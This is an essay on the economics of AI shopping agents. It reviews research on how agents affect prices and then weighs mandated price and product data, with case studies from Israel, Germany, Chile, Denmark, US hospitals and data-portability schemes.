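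Agents make it easier to check each seller and can make each check more thorough. *Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) shows that these two improvements can have opposite effects on buyers once sellers set their prices in response. In the paper's example, a customer is looking for a caterer. Each check takes effort and reveals whether the caterer fits the customer's needs, but the customer learns some things, such as how the food tastes, only at the event.

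A simple example has ten equally good caterers. Customers check them in order of price, starting with the cheapest, and hire the first one that fits. The most expensive caterer therefore has a chance only with customers who have rejected the other nine. That is 0.2% of customers if half of caterers pass a quick check, but 13% if a more thorough check passes only a fifth of them. With the thorough check, being the most expensive is much less of a handicap, so caterers have less reason to keep their prices down.

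In return, customers avoid caterers who would have let them down. Lucier and colleagues prove that in some markets customers lose more from the weaker competition than they gain from avoiding bad choices. Cheaper checks, by contrast, never leave customers worse off in their model, provided that the firms customers have learned about are all alike. Whether this holds when firms differ is an open question. The model also gives every customer the same search costs, so it doesn't cover markets where only some people have agents.

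Thorough checks can do harm even when prices are fixed. A caterer might fail a check only because one host wanted a vegan menu. If later customers see the failure but not the reason, they may reject a caterer that would suit most people. Recording the reason for each failure solves that problem, but it doesn't restore the lost competition.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes another way a good assistant can raise prices. In the model, three sellers offer products of high, middle and low quality, and each seller must charge all customers the same price. A platform normally shows customers two of the three products. An AI assistant considers all three and shows each customer the two that suit them best, so some people see the middle product beside the high-quality one and others see it beside the low-quality one.

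Suppose the middle seller's headphones cost nothing to make, and 100 people who also consider the premium pair will buy them at $60. An assistant now also shows the headphones to 40 bargain hunters, who would pay $40. Cutting the price to $40 would bring in $5,600 from all 140 buyers, while keeping it at $60 brings in $6,000 from the first 100. The seller therefore keeps the price at $60, and the assistant has given the bargain hunters more choice without making anything cheaper. On a platform that already showed the high- and middle-quality products, the assistant can cause both prices to rise.

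An agent that chooses for the buyer can also push prices up. Without AI, buyers in the model give too little weight to differences in quality, which limits how much the seller of the better product can charge. An agent gives quality its full weight, so that seller can charge more.

Some customers in the model lose even though the assistant recommends the best product for them and its price has fallen. The premium headphones seemed worth the money when compared with the cheapest pair, but the price gap stands out more when they are compared with a middle pair that is nearly as good, and some people switch to headphones that suit them less. Guo and colleagues find that buyers as a group can still gain when this happens.

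Accuracy may help buyers less than we would expect. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) had a language model choose between two sellers' subscriptions with complicated terms. The model picked the best offer 84% of the time with a calculator, but only 69% of the time when it was instead given the correct total for each offer. Buyers also did better with the calculator when Ning weighted every combination of sellers' prices and descriptions equally.

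Sellers won't use every combination equally often, so Ning worked out which patterns of offers neither seller would have a reason to change. In the worst of these for buyers, consumer surplus was 33 units with the calculator and 53 with the totals. A model that makes few mistakes overall can still make them on the offers most profitable for sellers, who then have a reason to make those offers more often. This evidence is fairly weak, because when Ning resampled the scenarios and solved the sellers' problem again, the advantage of the totals ranged from minus 13 to 34 units.

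### Agents that wait for a lower price

In *Strategic Buying Agents*, Fu and Hu (2026) design rules for an agent that must buy something within a fixed period and can wait for the price to fall. If the agent knows how often prices change and how they vary, it should buy when the price drops below a threshold that changes as the deadline approaches. If it has to learn how prices vary, the threshold also depends on what it has seen so far. If it knows only the highest and lowest possible prices, it does best to pick a threshold at random to protect against the worst case.

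Fu and Hu tested these rules on nearly 49,000 recorded prices for 367 Amazon products and found them competitive. Language models seemed to do better at choosing a rule and estimating its inputs than at deciding directly whether to buy or wait. But the prices were historical, so sellers couldn't react to the agent. The test therefore measures what one patient buyer could save, as the rental market example does when the companies' terms are held fixed.

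If many buyers wait, a shop may stop holding sales. Suppose a suitcase costs a shop $60 and sells for $200, except in every fourth week, when it sells for $100. Each week 100 people arrive who would pay $200 and buy at once. The sale attracts 300 bargain hunters, who bring in $12,000 of profit. The shop gives up $10,000 on the 100 people who would have paid $200 that week, so it gains $2,000 overall.

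Now a tenth of the people who arrive in the other three weeks get agents that wait for the sale. That costs the shop another $3,000, and the sale no longer pays, so the shop stops holding it. The agent users are back to paying $200, and the 300 bargain hunters, who may never have had an agent, go without a suitcase. A shop might instead offer smaller discounts or hold sales at irregular times, either of which would reduce what agent users save by waiting.

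### Two agents with the same idea of fairness

So far the seller has posted a price and the buyer's agent has taken it or left it. When both sides use agents with firm orders, they may lose the sale even if the orders look compatible. Xie gives an exact condition for this. A seller's agent must leave the buyer a share η of what it estimates the product is worth to the buyer, m_S. The buyer's agent must keep at least a share σ of its own estimate, m_B. They can trade only if

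(1 − η)m_S ≤ (1 − σ)m_B

Suppose the shop and the buyer both think it fair for the buyer to keep 20% of what a product is worth to them. The shop's agent estimates that a lamp is worth $100 to the buyer, so it asks for $80. The buyer's agent estimates $90, so it can pay at most $72. No sale takes place, even though the lamp cost the shop $40 and both sides would gain at either price. To make the sale, the shop would have to leave the buyer at least 28% of the value by its own estimate. When both sides use the same percentage, a sale happens only if the shop's estimate is no higher than the buyer's. If each is equally likely to have the higher estimate, half of these sales fail.

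The shop can't solve this by proving that it followed its rule, because $80 does follow the rule. It might do better to show the buyer's agent why the shop's estimate is higher, for example with a record of similar lamps the buyer has bought. The agent may then raise its own estimate and accept the $80. The sale goes through, but the proof also helps the shop charge more, and Xie warns that sellers may provide too much proof when it has this effect.

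In Xie's model, owners can't change their instructions after the agents have formed their estimates, but real owners could let their agents make a second offer. An agent told to match the lowest price for an equivalent lamp elsewhere would avoid the problem, because it wouldn't need to estimate how much its owner values the lamp.

When two agents do agree, the split may depend on whose software each side uses. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, simulated supply-chain bargaining and found that swapping which AI provider's model sold and which bought shifted the split of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points. On the $400 gain from the sofa in the earlier example, that would be $28 to $72. Instructions about how patient to be, which cost nothing to change, had a much larger effect.

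### What would settle the disagreement

These models disagree mainly because they give agents different jobs and sellers different options. Agents that avoid a fee raise the price for other buyers if sellers only break even and keep the fee, while agents that compare prices lower it for others if sellers must charge everyone the same. Huang and Xiao's companies had some fee revenue to lose and often chose to drop the fees, so renters without an agent ended up about as well off as before. Each assumption fits some markets better than others. Hotels and airlines, for example, can already vary prices by customer much more easily than supermarkets, which print their prices on the shelf.

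The most useful field data would show the full amount people pay, after fees and discounts, and whether they used an agent. Few outsiders have both. An experiment would also have to assign agents by town, because a gap between users and non-users in the same town could mean that users pay less or that non-users pay more, as with the $10 gap between the two halves of the rental customers. Researchers would then compare what people without agents pay in towns where many others have them and in towns where few do.

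Such an experiment needn't be enormous if the harm is as large as the simple fee example suggests. If average rental bills in similar towns vary with a standard deviation of $8, about 40 towns with agents and 40 without would give an 80% chance of detecting a $5 rise for everyone else. Detecting a $0.40 rise would take more than 6,000 towns on each side, but a harm that small would matter much less. Researchers should also record how customers can cancel, because if companies in towns with many agents start requiring a phone call, agent users' savings will shrink even if no price changes.

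This design works only where sellers set prices locally. For goods sold at one national price, economists would have to compare products that agents handle well with similar products that they don't. The study of life insurance in the 1990s did roughly this by comparing term policies with whole life policies. It is encouraging evidence about easier search, but the comparison sites of the time only compared prices and didn't cancel anyone's extras, so the study can't show who pays when agents avoid fees.

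## The case for mandated price and product data

Even an AI agent that acts only in the buyer's interest will buy badly if a shop hides a fee until the last page of checkout or blocks the agent from its site. Supporters of mandated data would require sellers to publish their prices, terms and product attributes in a form any software can read, and to give customers their own records on request.

The idea is older than AI shopping agents. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a scheme called RECAP, for Record, Evaluate, and Compare Alternative Prices. The Obama administration adopted a version and called it smart disclosure, a term also used in *Smarter Information, Smarter Consumers* (Thaler and Tucker, 2013). Smart disclosure means releasing complex information promptly, in standard formats that software can read, so that people can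 make informed choices. According to Credit Slips' *Disclosure 3.0* (2013), a White House task force wanted firms to publish data on "the full range of their service offerings", which websites would turn into recommendations.

The website often also needs data about the customer. Suppose one phone plan costs $20 a month plus $5 a gigabyte, and another costs a flat $40. The first is cheaper for anyone who uses less than four gigabytes. Few people know how many gigabytes they use, but their phone company does.

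### One product's record

Suppose a shop sells a box of 60 dishwasher tablets for $15 and adds a $3 service fee to every order. A workable standard would make it publish something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product identifier | 012345678905 (the number under the barcode) |
| Quantity | 60 tablets |
| Price and unit price | $15.00, or 25 cents a tablet |
| Compulsory fees | $3.00 service fee per order |
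| All-in price | $18.00 for one box, or 30 cents a tablet |
| Conditions | Open to anyone; no minimum order; no subscription |
| Delivery and returns | Free delivery in 3 days; free returns for 30 days |
| Attributes | Phosphate-free; individually wrapped |
| Time stamp | Set at 9:00 a.m. on December 1, 2026; honoured for 30 minutes after an agent reads it |
| Personal data | Not used to set this price |

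A rival sells the same box for $16.80 with no fees, which is 28 cents a tablet. That is cheaper than the first shop for one box but more expensive for two. The first shop charges its fee only once per order, so two boxes there cost $33, or 27.5 cents a tablet. An agent can work this out only if the record lists the fee separately and marks it as applying to the whole order.

The promise to honour the price matters as much as the price, because without it a shop could publish $15 and charge $17 when the agent arrived. The last field would be more useful than a disclosure label on a web page, because an agent that found personal data in use could automatically recheck the price as a guest. The private shopping protocols already carry some of these fields, but each shop decides which agents receive them.

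### When there is no single price

If the shop charges each customer a different amount, no single number can fill the record's price field. The standard must then require a list price, a pricing rule or a record of the offers made.

A list price is the easiest price to publish but the least informative. The headphone shop could list $70 and keep sending Ben his $30 coupon. An agent that compared shops by list price would send Ben to a shop that charges everyone $50, although he could have paid $40 at the headphone shop with his coupon.

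A pricing rule works well for a simple coupon, such as $30 off for anyone who hasn't bought in six months. ZipRecruiter's model used 133 variables, which no customer could understand. But Ben's agent could use such a formula without understanding it, by entering his details to get $40. It could also try other details to see which would lower the price, so the shop would have to rely on facts that customers can't easily change or fake. Rivals could run the formula too, and undercut the shop wherever its prices were highest.

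CMS's *CY 2026 OPPS and Ambulatory Surgical Center Final Rule* (2025) requires American hospitals to publish data on past prices when their price for an insurer depends on a percentage or a formula. For each such service, they must report the median allowed amount over the previous 12 to 15 months, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the number of payments behind these figures. CMS began enforcing this on April 1, 2026.

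Suppose the headphone shop had to do the same after 1,000 people like Ada and 1,000 like Ben had visited. About 417 would have bought at $70 and 333 at $40. The 10th percentile of prices paid would be $40, and the median and 90th percentile would both be $70. Ada's agent would learn that some people pay $40, but not how to get that price. These figures also leave out the 1,250 visitors who refused the price they saw. If the shop had quoted $200 to another 1,000 visitors, none of whom bought, the published figures would be the same, so a standard for shops should cover offers as well as sales.

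### Israel's supermarkets

Israel has come closest to testing the whole idea on everyday shopping. Since May 20, 2015, a law passed after the 2011 protests over the cost of living has required supermarket chains to post the price of every item in every store. The chains update this data daily, or within an hour if a price changes. Ater and Rigbi (2019), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, studied 69 products in 61 stores belonging to five chains. They had a survey firm record shelf prices in the months before the law took effect, so they knew what shoppers had paid when prices were harder to compare.

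Prices fell by 4% to 5% more than in the comparison groups. These included the same products in the chains' online shops, where prices were already public; other products whose prices a consumer organisation was already publishing; and products at drugstores and small grocers, which the law exempted. Each comparison has weaknesses. Online shopping might have changed for other reasons in 2015, for example, but that wouldn't explain the similar results from the other comparisons. Prices fell most at the more expensive chains and at stores with less local competition.

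Publication also led the chains to largely stop charging different prices at different branches, which greatly reduced one kind of price discrimination without a ban. Ater and Rigbi think the chains worried about looking unfair once customers could see the differences.

Shoppers hardly used the new comparison websites, but journalists used the files to run price surveys, and discount chains quoted the surveys in their advertisements. The files therefore helped people who never looked at them. Agents could also help shoppers who don't use them, if enough others do, and they could compare prices for a particular household's whole shopping list, which a newspaper can't do.

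### German petrol stations

Since 2013 German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the competition authority in real time. The authority gives the data free to apps and websites, and within a year 44 of them were publishing it, according to ProMarket. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026) studied the effect in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* Montag's summary in ProMarket compares German prices with those in France, where the rules hadn't changed. Prices fell by about 3% for petrol and 2% for diesel. That is a large cut for the industry, because tax and crude oil make up most of the price and leave a margin of only about 10 cents.

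Diesel drivers used the apps more but gained less. They drive about twice as far as petrol drivers, so they probably paid more attention to prices even before the apps existed. The rule also had a smaller effect where a fuel station had no rival within five kilometres, and a larger effect where local radio stations read out the prices.

Forecourt Trader's *German Fuel Finder leads to “no clear reduction” in fuel costs* reports the opposite claim, made at a British trade conference, that the scheme had brought no meaningful change in average prices. Average prices move mainly with oil and tax, so the comparison with France is better evidence, provided nothing else made prices in the two countries diverge at the same time.

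German stations later began to change their prices more than 20 times a day, according to *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026), and drivers found it hard to know when to fill up. In April 2026 Germany limited stations to one price rise a day, at noon. The paper's early results suggest that this made searching simpler but raised average margins. The data cover only about two weeks on each side of the change, when energy was unusually expensive. An agent could easily track 20 price changes a day, so as agents spread there will be less reason to restrict price changes to help people who check by hand.

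### How publication raised the price of concrete

Denmark's competition authority also hoped to help buyers. Concrete makers had public list prices but gave most builders confidential discounts, often of a quarter or more. In October 1993 the authority decided to collect invoices from 18 plants and publish each plant's list price, average price and average of its five lowest prices. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while consumer prices rose by about 2%.

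Secret discounts are hard for rivals to detect and punish. Suppose two plants each sell 50 loads of concrete a quarter at $100 a load, and each load costs $80 to supply, so each plant earns $1,000 a quarter. One plant secretly cuts its price to $95, wins 30 extra loads and earns $1,200. Its rival sees orders fall but can't tell whether a competitor or a slow building season caused the drop. When the rival discovers the discount, both plants charge $85 a load for one quarter, and the plant that cut its price first earns $250 instead of $1,000.

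If the discount stays secret for a year, the plant gains $800 and then loses $750, so cutting its price leaves it $50 ahead. If published figures reveal the discount after six months, the plant gains only $400 before losing the $750, so it does better to keep its price at $100. The builders who would have got the discount then pay more.

Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations for the price increase. Construction was recovering, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994, but it remained below its 1991 level. In 1987, plants had used only about 41% of their capacity to produce over 50% more concrete than in 1994. The price of cement fell. Prices also converged most clearly around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly every plant. The study has no comparison group like those in Israel, so it can't rule out every other cause, but coordination fits the evidence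 better than a shortage. The authority stopped publishing in 1996, noting that the gap between list and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen.

The concrete discounts were personalised prices, and Denmark published something close to a record of the offers made. The Danish case is therefore a serious warning about publishing such records. Prices rose even though publication was delayed by three months.

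### Chilean drivers who didn't search

In Chile, petrol stations must update a government website within 15 minutes of changing a price at the pump. The government introduced the rule region by region between March and July 2012, so Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, could compare places that already had it with places that didn't yet. Margins rose by 9% on average, with the largest increases in poorer areas and the smallest in richer ones, where more people looked up prices on a smartphone app. Margins fell in some of the areas where people searched most.

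The Chilean and German schemes both gave drivers and stations the same live prices. But German stations already knew their rivals' prices well, so the new data mainly helped drivers. Developers could also get the data more easily in Germany, according to ProMarket. In Chile, stations appear to have used the data better than many of their customers did.

Coordination can take years to develop. Luco cites a study of petrol stations in Perth, Australia, which had to report their prices a day in advance. The stations took twelve years to learn to use the system to act as an effective cartel. Ater and Rigbi's data end in July 2016, just over a year after the Israeli law took effect, so the data can't show whether the supermarkets later learned to do the same.

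### American hospital prices

US hospitals have had to publish prices in machine-readable files since January 2021. In *The hospital price transparency rule is working, but patients still need help*, Yaraghi and Pan (2025) found that Florida patients who paid for planned treatment themselves became more likely to choose hospitals that had complied. Insured patients, whose insurance pays much of the bill, and emergency patients, who have no time to compare, did not change their behaviour.

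According to NPR's *Hospitals are posting prices for patients. It's mostly industry using the data* (2026), the main users of the files are insurers and hospital groups, who take them into negotiations. Turquoise Health's *Is price transparency helping?* reports that high negotiated rates at more than 200 hospitals fell by 6.3% a year between December 2021 and June 2024, while low rates rose by 3.4%. At that pace, a $2,000 scan would cost $1,874 after a year and a $1,000 scan would cost $1,034, so the average price would fall but patients at the cheaper hospital would pay more.

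Turquoise Health sells price data, and rates might have converged anyway, because unusually high rates tend to move closer to the average at the next negotiation. Xiao, Boe and colleagues, some of whom also work for a price-data company, provide stronger support in *Transparency, Repricing, and Price Convergence in Cancer Care*. They found that prices fell more for procedures where more hospitals disclosed their prices. Each extra 10 percentage points of disclosure was associated with an annual price change 0.82 points lower.

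A randomised trial in New York gives cleaner evidence of who learns from published prices. In *The Impact of Price Transparency in Outpatient Provider Markets*, Barnes, Glied and colleagues found that a tool showing what doctors charged raised those charges by 0.75%, with no sign that patients shopped around more. Most of the increase came from cheaper doctors, who had apparently learned that they could charge more.

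Hospitals can also lower their published prices without changing what anyone pays. Chicago Booth's *In Health Care, Transparency May Affect Prices, but Not Patients’ Bills* describes a study in which hospitals' official charges fell under earlier rules, but the payments they negotiated with insurers did not change significantly. The American Hospital Association's *Hospital Price Transparency* (2026) complains that the current files list rates for single items but omit the rules insurers use to turn those rates into a bill. The association represents the hospitals that bear the cost of compliance, but an agent would also need those rules to calculate a bill.

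### When published prices help buyers

These cases differ in what buyers and sellers already knew. Publication is most likely to lower prices when buyers know little, sellers already watch one another, and many sellers compete. It is most likely to raise prices when a few sellers compete repeatedly and win customers with secret discounts. The type of product matters less, since petrol prices rose after publication in one country and fell in another.

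Compulsory price reporting would help buyers more if AI agents searched for them every time. Stühmeier shows in *Price Disclosure Rules and Consumer Price Comparison* that such reporting helps buyers if they compare prices as much as before, but that it can lead them to compare less, which may raise prices overall. People may stop checking when they expect to save little, whereas an agent that can compare prices for a fraction of a cent has little reason to stop.

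But sellers' software can read the same files. Suppose two shops each sell to 10 customers an hour and make $10 on each sale. If one cuts its price by $1 and wins all the other's customers, it earns $180 an hour instead of $100. Once the rival matches the cut, the first shop earns only $90. Over a ten-hour day, the first shop gains $350 from the cut if the rival takes five hours to match it, and loses $10 if the rival takes one. If the rival's software matches the cut within a minute, hardly any customers have time to switch, even with agents, and neither shop will want to cut first.

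A regulator might therefore want to show prices to buyers but hide them from sellers. That is difficult when any seller can run a buyer's agent, and it may backfire if only some sellers lose access. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol stations after a legal settlement cut one firm off from detailed data on its rivals' prices. Competition weakened, because a firm that can't see its rivals' price cuts won't respond to them, so rivals can more easily rely on its price.

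Austria publishes prices for only the cheaper half of its petrol stations. Sellers could still monitor those prices, but a station that raised its price along with its rivals would risk disappearing from the apps.

For personalised prices, a private quote avoids most of the danger. The law could require the headphone shop to tell Ben's authorised agent what it would charge him, and to honour that price, without publishing it. Rivals would not see his discount, and his agent could still compare it with quotes from other shops. Under such a rule, concrete makers could have kept giving secret discounts while builders' agents collected quotes from all of them.

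### All-in price rules

Requiring sellers to show all-in prices asks less of them than requiring them to publish a data file. The FTC's rule on unfair or deceptive fees, in force since May 12, 2025, covers live-event tickets and short-term lodging, including hotels. A seller that shows a price must show the total including compulsory fees, though it may leave out taxes and shipping. California's SB 478, in force since July 2024, sets a similar rule for most consumer goods and services.

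The hotel room advertised at $120 with a $45 fee must therefore appear as $165, and a traveller who sorts by price will see the $150 room first. Even an agent that reads ordinary web pages benefits, because it no longer has to reach the last step of the purchase to find the fee. This removes one of the agents' worst weaknesses and only requires sellers to change their websites.

Huang and Xiao say that all-in price rules shift fee revenue rather than eliminate it, citing two 2026 studies, Jiwon Yang's of SB 478 and one of short-term rentals by Ginger Zhe Jin, Liad Wagman and Jingyi Xing. Suppose a flat costs $100 a night plus a $50 cleaning fee. If the owner drops the fee and charges $110 a night, a five-night guest still pays $550, while a one-night guest pays $110 instead of $150. Owners who mostly host short stays would have to raise the nightly price further to replace the fee. A rule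 that makes prices easier to compare can therefore help buyers even if the average bill barely changes, because they can choose the flat that is cheapest for their own stay.

Firms can most easily avoid an all-in price rule by making a compulsory fee optional but preselected, like the car rental extra. A published record should therefore list optional extras and how to decline them, which the rule alone doesn't require.

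### Returning customers' records

Britain's version of smart disclosure, midata, began in 2011 as a voluntary programme in which companies would give customers their records in a reusable form. Some banks let customers download a year's transactions as a file, which they could upload to a comparison site. Few people will do that to save a little on a current account. Open banking replaced the file with a direct connection, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create similar "smart data" schemes in other industries, which can cover prices and products as well as customers' records.

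Australia's Consumer Data Right, which began with the largest banks in 2020 and reached energy in 2022, covers both product data and customer data. Banks publish their interest rates, fees and conditions for any software to read, and share a customer's own data with accredited firms if the customer agrees. An agent could use both to choose a savings account. But a 2024 review for the Australian Banking Association, whose members pay for the system, found that only about 0.3% of bank customers were sharing data at the end of 2023. Sharing data requires a new app and several consent screens, so the right is of little use to people who never get round to comparing accounts. It might become useful to them through an agent they already use for other things.

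In 2025 a court blocked the US rule on financial data, usually called section 1033 after a part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finishes reconsidering it. The bureau has reopened questions including who may act as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge for access. A narrow definition of a representative could exclude AI agents, and a fee for each request could make an agent that checks accounts daily too expensive to run.

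An article in The Regulatory Review proposes extending data portability to AI agents, so that people could take their preferences and purchase histories to a competitor. Otherwise, a user whose agent started favouring sponsors would have to either keep using it or switch to one that had none of this data. The article also suggests standard labels, checked by outside auditors, that show which sources an agent consults and whether it favours affiliated sellers.

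Portability can also weaken firms' incentive to collect useful data, as in Jin and Vasserman's simulations of monitored driving. This objection is stronger when a firm has paid to create the data than when it only has a record of what someone bought.

### Product passports

Prices are of little use to an agent that can't tell whether two products are equally good. In the mock shop experiments, agents relied heavily on ratings and sometimes on descriptions that sellers had rewritten for the agents. An agent with reliable facts about how long a washing machine is expected to last would need both less.

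The EU's digital product passport should supply some of these facts. A 2024 law on sustainable product design lets the European Commission require passports for each type of product. People or software can open a passport through a code on the product. Depending on the product, it may cover materials, durability, repair and recycling. Passports become compulsory for electric car batteries and some other batteries in February 2027, and the Commission's early priorities include textiles, furniture, tyres and mattresses.

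A passport doesn't contain a price, but its product identifier would let an agent match it with a shop's price record. Suppose one washing machine costs $500 and should last five years, and another costs $800 and should last ten. An agent that sees only prices picks the first, even though it costs $100 a year and the second costs $80. The comparison depends on the durability figure, which comes from the manufacturer. This is Akerlof's problem again, and the passport helps only if inspectors test some machines and punish makers who exaggerate.

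### Which designs suit agents

| Design | Main cost | How to check it | How sellers may get round it | Best use for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-in price rule | Changing adverts and websites | Compare the first price with the final bill | Make fees optional but preselected | Any purchase with fees |
| Live price file | Low for chains, higher for small shops | Buy a sample of items | Stale prices; products unique to one shop | Groceries, fuel and other standard goods |
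| Record of past prices | Collecting and summarising payments | Audit the seller's accounts | Mix unlike customers in one average | Spotting sellers worth bargaining with |
| Private quote for an agent | Answering requests securely | Send matched test customers | Quote agents more than people | Insurance, credit and personalised prices |
| Customers' own records | A secure connection | Compare with past bills | Delays and awkward consent screens | Phone, energy and bank accounts |
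| Product passport | Testing and supply-chain records | Test products | Exaggerate or report vague attributes | Durable goods |

The cost per sale of maintaining a live price file depends mostly on the seller's size. If the file costs $10,000 a year, a chain with 20 million sales pays a twentieth of a cent per sale, while a corner shop with 20,000 sales pays 50 cents. Israel's exemption for small grocers was therefore sensible, although it leaves agents unable to compare them.

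Posted prices are fairly easy to enforce. If 5% of the prices in a shop's file are wrong, an inspector who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Agents could do much of this checking by reporting whenever a shop charges more than the price in its file.

Under Britain's Fuel Finder, a simple reporting scheme, petrol stations have had to report price changes within half an hour since February 2026. By August, about 97% of them had registered, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, had sent 1,166 letters without imposing a fine (CMA, 2026). But it is easier to check whether stations have registered than whether they report honestly. Auto Express' *Fuel Finder fail* found that around 1,750 stations had submitted no change for more than a week, which the motoring organisation RAC considered implausible. The CMA replies that small and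 rural stations change their prices less often. The UK government's *Fuel Finder for drivers* forecasts that the scheme will save car-owning households an average of £40 a year, but the CMA was still worried about high margins in August.

At the other extreme, Yaraghi and Pan estimate that 34.5% of hospitals fully complied with price transparency rules in 2024. The government told only 27 hospitals between June 2022 and May 2025 that it would fine them. It has since warned 500 hospitals, which face fines of up to $2 million each, according to EMARKETER's *500 hospitals risk hefty fines under stricter price transparency rules*. The threat may improve hospitals' price files, but a patient's bill depends on what the doctors find, so even a complete file won't contain the total.

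Retailers can most easily prevent comparison through a price file by selling products that no other shop has. If a manufacturer gives each chain its own version of the same television, with its own barcode, an agent will find only one seller for each version. Requiring shops to publish product attributes would help, because two televisions with the same panel, ports and energy use are probably similar enough for most buyers. If the law covered only prices, the agent would have to identify similar models from each shop's own descriptions.
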